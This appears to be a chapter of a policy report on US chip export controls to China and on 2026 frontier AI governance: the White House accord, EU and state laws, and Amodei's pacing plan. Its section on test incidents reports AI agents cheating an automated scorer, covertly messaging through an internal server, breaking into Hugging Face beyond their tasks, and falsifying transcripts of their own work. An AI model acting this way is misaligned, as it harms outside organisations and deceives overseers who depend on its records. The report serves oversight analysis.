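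BIS now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, which surprised companies that had built data centres for this purpose. The new rule requires exporters to find out who owns a data centre's customers, and The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that they must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Exporters therefore do much of the checking, although they have a commercial interest in completing the sale.

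As of early December 2026, China still cannot legally buy Nvidia's most advanced chips. BIS can license the H200, but Nvidia is not shipping it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says no further restrictions are needed, while many members of Congress want more.

### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese companies own or can use, and reached these estimates:

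| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, which puts China's share at

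2.8 / 20 = 14%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a much lower figure for the end of 2025, just over 5%. Most of the gap exists because Epoch AI counted only chips that Chinese companies had bought openly. Without the smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.36 million, or 7% of the world's. A second ChinaTalk analyst also arrived at about 2.8 million, working from what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. The agreement is encouraging, but both totals could still be far off, since nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much they rent to Chinese customers.

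These figures can support opposite conclusions about whether the controls work. Smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of ChinaTalk's total, so more than half of China's computing power came by routes that the controls were meant to close or had left open. But Chinese companies would be unlikely to pay smugglers' prices or build in Malaysia if they could get enough good chips at home. The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without cutting it off. The size of their effect is unknown because nobody knows how much computing power China would have had without them.

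### Nvidia's case against controls and the reply

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that bans strengthen Nvidia's Chinese rivals by forcing Chinese companies to buy from them. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, as Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu* reports. In his view, sales keep China dependent on American technology and pay for the research that keeps the United States ahead. He has complained that a $50 billion market is effectively closed to American companies, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

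ChinaTalk's count gives the first part of his case some support, since Chinese-made chips supply about twice as much computing power as legal imports. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. A ban on chips creates demand for Huawei's products, while the restrictions on equipment and memory limit how many it can make. The encryption controls had no similar limit on foreign production, because foreign programmers needed nothing from the United States.

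China's conduct also counts against Huang's argument. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, China restricted both, so it appears to want self-sufficiency even when American chips are available. Huang could fairly answer that Chinese leaders learned not to rely on Nvidia after years of American restrictions, but even if he is right, resuming sales would not restore their trust.

The argument about research income is weak at present. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, on revenue of $115.8 billion. Licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion. If Nvidia captured the whole $50 billion market, it would add

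50 / (4 × 115.8) ≈ 11%

to annual revenue at the current rate. This would be welcome to shareholders, but Nvidia isn't short of money for research. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, warned in 2023 that tighter controls would mean a "permanent loss of opportunities", yet expected no immediate material effect, according to Albany Herald's *Nvidia says US curbs on AI chip sales to China*. The argument would be stronger if demand elsewhere collapsed.

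Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment at all, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). He too has a commercial stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and needs many chips itself.

### A regulator that shares in the sale

Enforcement depends heavily on the seller, because Nvidia knows far more than BIS about where its chips go. It can visit customers, count their machines and refuse to supply them, but it earns the same from a chip whether or not a smuggler later moves it to China. In 2025 Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). On 3 December 2026 he told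 senators that he did believe smuggling was happening. He maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* (2026).

The Megaspeed investigation shows how closely the seller and the regulator can become entangled. According to the official timeline in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe*, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list that June. The New York Times found that a Malaysian subsidiary still received large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

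In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, asked the investigators for a meeting and said Kessler had allowed him to contact them. This alarmed some of them because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject. The Commerce Department later paused its work at the request of the Justice Department, which took over the case. According to International Business Times UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm Linked to Jensen Huang*, the reporting does not establish that Nvidia improperly caused the pause. Other agencies had proposed extra export restrictions on Megaspeed, but the Commerce Department did not impose them, and Bessent later publicly criticised the delay.

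The case became a scandal in November 2026, when Huang admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned, but Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s top lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) acknowledges that Bessent's department and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, wrote that month's rule on rented chips.

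After questioning Huang and Teter, Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026)). Nvidia has since created a chief compliance officer post and a board committee on national security. It has also developed software to help detect diverted chips (Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*). These steps could help a good deal, but Nvidia took them under threat of tougher laws and might drop them once the threat passes.

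The US government also has a direct financial interest in sales. If the 25% tariff applied to all of Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the October quarter, it raised

0.25 × $2.4 billion = $600 million.

That is tiny next to the federal budget, so revenue alone probably did not drive the policy. Trump's wish for a deal with Xi and Nvidia's importance to the American economy are more likely reasons. But the payment turns a security restriction into something a company can bargain over, and it means the government loses money when a licensing officer refuses a sale.

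Several layers of the chip controls can fail together because they depend on the same administration. It sets the thresholds, grants the licences, investigates smugglers and negotiates trade with China, and it relies on Nvidia for much of its information. When the administration and Nvidia both want more exports, only Congress, the press and foreign governments are left to object. The Dutch and Japanese governments have restricted their companies' sales of chipmaking equipment at Washington's urging, and they will find those restrictions harder to defend at home if the United States takes a cut of Nvidia's sales to the same customers.

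## Frontier AI in 2026: the test escapes, the four-layer accord and the law

The US government restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy, but no federal law requires American companies to show that the models they train on such chips are safe. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The White House responded with a voluntary agreement. Europe and a few American states have binding rules, and Congress is considering more.

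### How OpenAI's agents escaped

The largest break-in grew out of a training run that OpenAI started on 7 May. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the early stages from OpenAI's August talk at a security conference. OpenAI was training AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, in isolated computing environments. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task looked for a way around it and discovered it could leave files on an internal server. Other agents found the server and used it as a message board. The agents first reached the internet, indirectly, on 26 May. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports that they began probing Hugging Face on 13 May, which is hard to reconcile with their first reaching the internet on 26 May.

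On 26 June agents took control of the server, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, revoked the stolen credentials and fixed the flaw the agents had used. It now had evidence that agents could communicate without permission and break into one of its systems. Within days it began a large new round of tests in which agents could use the same server.

These tests measured how well models could attack software, so OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that received them tried to cheat the automated scorer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents joined a new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how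 the scorer worked. Their reasoning shows they knew this was outside their assigned tasks.

Some agents also falsified records of their own work. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A developer's monitoring staff and outside investigators both rely on such transcripts, so an agent that can alter them weakens two layers of control.

### Who noticed, and when

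Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. The responses came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Institution | What it noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | OpenAI | Dealt with the server outage, then continued testing |
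| About 14 July | Hugging Face | Detected an intrusion |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI | Detected the suspicious activity, told Hugging Face the next day and the public the day after |
| 29 July–16 August | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models | Investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI | Published separate reports |
| Mid-October | European Commission | Had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models |
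| 16 November | State of California | Sued OpenAI |
| 4 December | European Commission | Was planning formal investigations of both companies, according to Bloomberg |

Hugging Face noticed the attack about five days before OpenAI did, judging by the dates in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI then learned almost by accident that it was responsible. Willison recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

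OpenAI says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe. These guardrails evidently did not protect the tests, where the models were more dangerous because they had fewer restrictions. OpenAI also concludes that security controls must be "independent of one another" in preventing, detecting and limiting an attack, a principle nuclear engineers call defence in depth.

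No public body detected anything. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, summarises research once a year and has no right to inspect companies, so it depends on what developers and evaluators publish. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

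### What METR could investigate

OpenAI deserves some credit for bringing in outsiders during its own investigation. It shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the METR team back to address gaps in their drafts.

OpenAI also set the terms of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded the agents' behaviour in May, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's own investigation and plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version of the report contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the text.

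METR accepted no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. More seriously, it depends on companies to let it in. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and negotiating redactions. An unpaid evaluator still has to worry about losing a company's cooperation, much as a pollution auditor in Gujarat had to worry about losing a client's fees.

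The limits mattered because the investigation did not cover the managers' conduct. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported in late September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff noticed the danger before any other layer did, but lacked the authority to act on it.

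METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months. AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, which investigates American aviation accidents without needing an airline's invitation.

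### The disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. By 10 September it had reported a fourth case. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had entered another company's systems after a contractor's misconfigured test gave it internet access. Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. KTVU's list of these incidents suggests that disclosure depended a good deal on circumstances. Anthropic searched its records nine days after OpenAI's announcement made the danger obvious, while Google disclosed its incidents four months after they happened.

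Warnings from staff carried more weight by the autumn. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Ignoring them would have been much more embarrassing by then than it was in the spring.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. Four of the executives run companies that build frontier models: Amodei (Anthropic), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised to set up:

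| Layer | What it has to do | Who chooses the people | Who receives their findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | The company | The board committee |
| Internal checking team | Ensure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | The company | The board committee |
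| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | The company | The board committee |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversee the other layers and ensure that the company fixes any problems | The company | No outside body |

Only the auditor is outside the company, and the company chooses the auditor. The four clauses do not specify who pays for the audit, though presumably the company will, and they do not require anyone to publish the results. According to Business Standard, the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single method of testing. Gujarat's auditors reported false readings under similar conditions. A company that wanted a quick release could pick a lenient evaluator, understaff the checking team and share a bad report only with its board.

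The board committee is a weaker check at some companies than at others. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and can replace directors who obstruct him. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but had to reinstate him.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A public promise can still have some legal effect, because a company that falsely says it has independent auditors could face claims that it deceived customers or investors. The accord should also help safety staff at companies that had no outside evaluator, since they can now point to their chief executive's signature.

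Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord allows for both views, stating that the companies will carry out the four steps whether or not the law requires them to, but that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing, as did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Customers who dislike a signatory's restrictions can therefore turn to a company that did not sign.

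The federal government also reviews some models before release, but again only if companies agree. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an executive order of 2 June asks for a month's access to advanced models, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. A month might be enough to find dangerous hacking skills, but it would be tight for tests that involve laboratory work. In September a group of advocates complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the administration had not published the rules of this review. Outsiders could not tell what the government tested, or whether a bad result would have any consequences.

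### The laws in force

The strongest binding powers are in Europe, where officials can demand an examination that the company did not invite. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*).

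On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act exempts research and so does not cover these tests. The argument has some merit because the model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was one OpenAI used only internally. If the argument succeeds, Europe's strongest powers would apply only once a company put a model on the market, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened before that point.

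California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers have to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Lawmakers defined these incidents rather narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be

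0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion,

or 1,500 times as much.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The suit came almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure and may take years. But a court can compel a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath, which METR could not do. If the case goes far enough, it may establish who knew about the earlier incidents and what they did.

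New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. These state laws mostly require openness. A state can punish a company for hiding its safety framework or failing to follow it, but it has no general power to stop a dangerous model before release.

### Bills in Congress and the Paris Call

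The three main bills before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed. They differ on where the regulator would enter:

| Bill | Main feature | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Federal evaluations and the power to block a model | No binding federal safety standards |
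| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | The 2026 break-ins happened before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability when models harm third parties | Most of its measures would take 18 months to start |

The SAFE AI draft comes closest to addressing the problems the break-ins exposed. Under it, companies could not choose the government's evaluators or threaten to stop inviting them. A company in Hugging Face's position could also recover its losses from the developer, which would give developers a financial reason to secure their tests. A fourth proposal, from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Casar put it in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

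Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. France and Canada signed, but the United States and China did not. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, and Google and Meta signed only the accord. The shared alerts could still be useful, because a warning from one laboratory might have prompted the others to check their test environments before July.

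### Amodei's plan to pace development

Amodei wants rules that would reach further into AI companies, including his own. He proposed three steps in September and restated them in his November essay. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic took the first step without waiting for its rivals. The pause pledge it withdrew in February was also a unilateral commitment.

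The November essay adds five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Companies would have to assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test models and audit companies. The authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable.
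- Evaluators with employee-like access would check whether companies follow their own safety measures.
- After a large advance in capability, a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait.
- The authorities could block training or deployment if a model reached a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

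Amodei's June proposal focused on testing before release. Extending the rules to training and internal use is probably the most important change, because a law that applied only from release onward would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

The waiting period is meant to keep people involved in recursive self-improvement. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. With a 60-day wait, a model ready in mid-July could not have helped improve its successors until mid-September, by which time the next one was finished or nearly finished. Researchers would have had two months to study the July model first. This assumes the July model was a large enough advance for the rule to apply, which someone would have to decide for each new model.

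Anthropic is trying out a shorter version of the wait that Amodei wants in law, between a sixth and a quarter as long. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model in research to make the next generation more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work, with more than 100 others to follow.

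A fixed wait is easy to check but crude, since it delays safe and dangerous models equally. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a scheme based on how risky each company's work is. A company could then move faster by making a strong case that its model was safe, or by switching to a safer method, even one ten times less efficient. But risk assessment is subjective, so the scheme would depend more than a fixed wait on a competent and honest government, and would give officials more room for favouritism.

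### Objections to the plan

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established companies can afford auditors and delays more easily than challengers, and a common slowdown could leave the current leaders in front. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, which fits this suspicion. Anthropic's shares also closed 15.9% higher on the day of the November essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have had other reasons to buy, since Amodei also said Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

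The details of the proposals weaken Sacks's case somewhat. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up could grow quite large before the rules affected it. The waiting period would also most affect the company with the best model, giving its rivals time to catch up. And self-policing, which Sacks prefers, does nothing to reduce the power of large companies.

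Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the proposals leave power with the industry. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, explains how that might happen. The leading laboratories already test their models and hire outsiders to test them too, so a legal duty to test changes little if a bad result has no consequences. Companies could also write risk reports that satisfy the law and reveal very little. He points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from the policy it treats as its own.

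Amodei accepts that self-regulation by large technology companies is not a complete solution. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with every safety rule. His plan includes a regulator that can stop a training run, so it would take more power from the industry than the accord does. Karpf's objection is stronger against what exists so far, because Anthropic can reverse every step it has taken. Amodei also promises that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but Anthropic itself would decide whether that point had been reached.

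Trump's objection is that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei himself says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose that a wait of two to three months held up American progress for its full length, and that Chinese developers did not slow down. It would use up between

2 / 12 ≈ 17% and 3 / 6 = 50%

of the lead. The real loss would be smaller, because companies could continue their research with older models, but a new wait after every large advance would add up.

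Amodei's answer is to slow China down by other means. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists a ban on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to remote access to data centres, better protection of models against theft, and stricter measures against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). One layer of containment would then depend on another, because American politicians will find it harder to defend a waiting period at home if smugglers, cloud companies and generous licences keep supplying China with computing power. Some precautions are worth taking even if they reduce the American lead, since a break-in by an American model would hurt Americans whether or not China was behind.

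### What the first evaluators found

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

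| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third (METR) | Employee-like | Similar to the second level |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents. This gives METR more independence than the accord requires and more than Anthropic first offered. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies still choose their evaluators. METR also wanted the right to interview staff privately, publish assessments promptly and disclose the limits on its access. thezvi considers the programme good but thinks it falls short of the employee-like access the companies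 promised.

METR published its most important findings so far on 5 November. They come from a separate project that began before the embedded programme, in which METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On a simple reading, the pace without that help would have been about

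1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

times the old one. METR considers both estimates very uncertain. It also gave little weight to informal staff polls in which employees said that AI made them up to 12 times as productive.

KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". A reader of the public report could not have discovered this. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, though it based this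 on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. Outside scrutiny may well have hastened that admission.

However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks to progress. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

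His second reason is serious, because in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, more information about rivals can make everyone less careful. It is a reason to keep the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator that can protect secrets. No American law gives a regulator routine access to the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.
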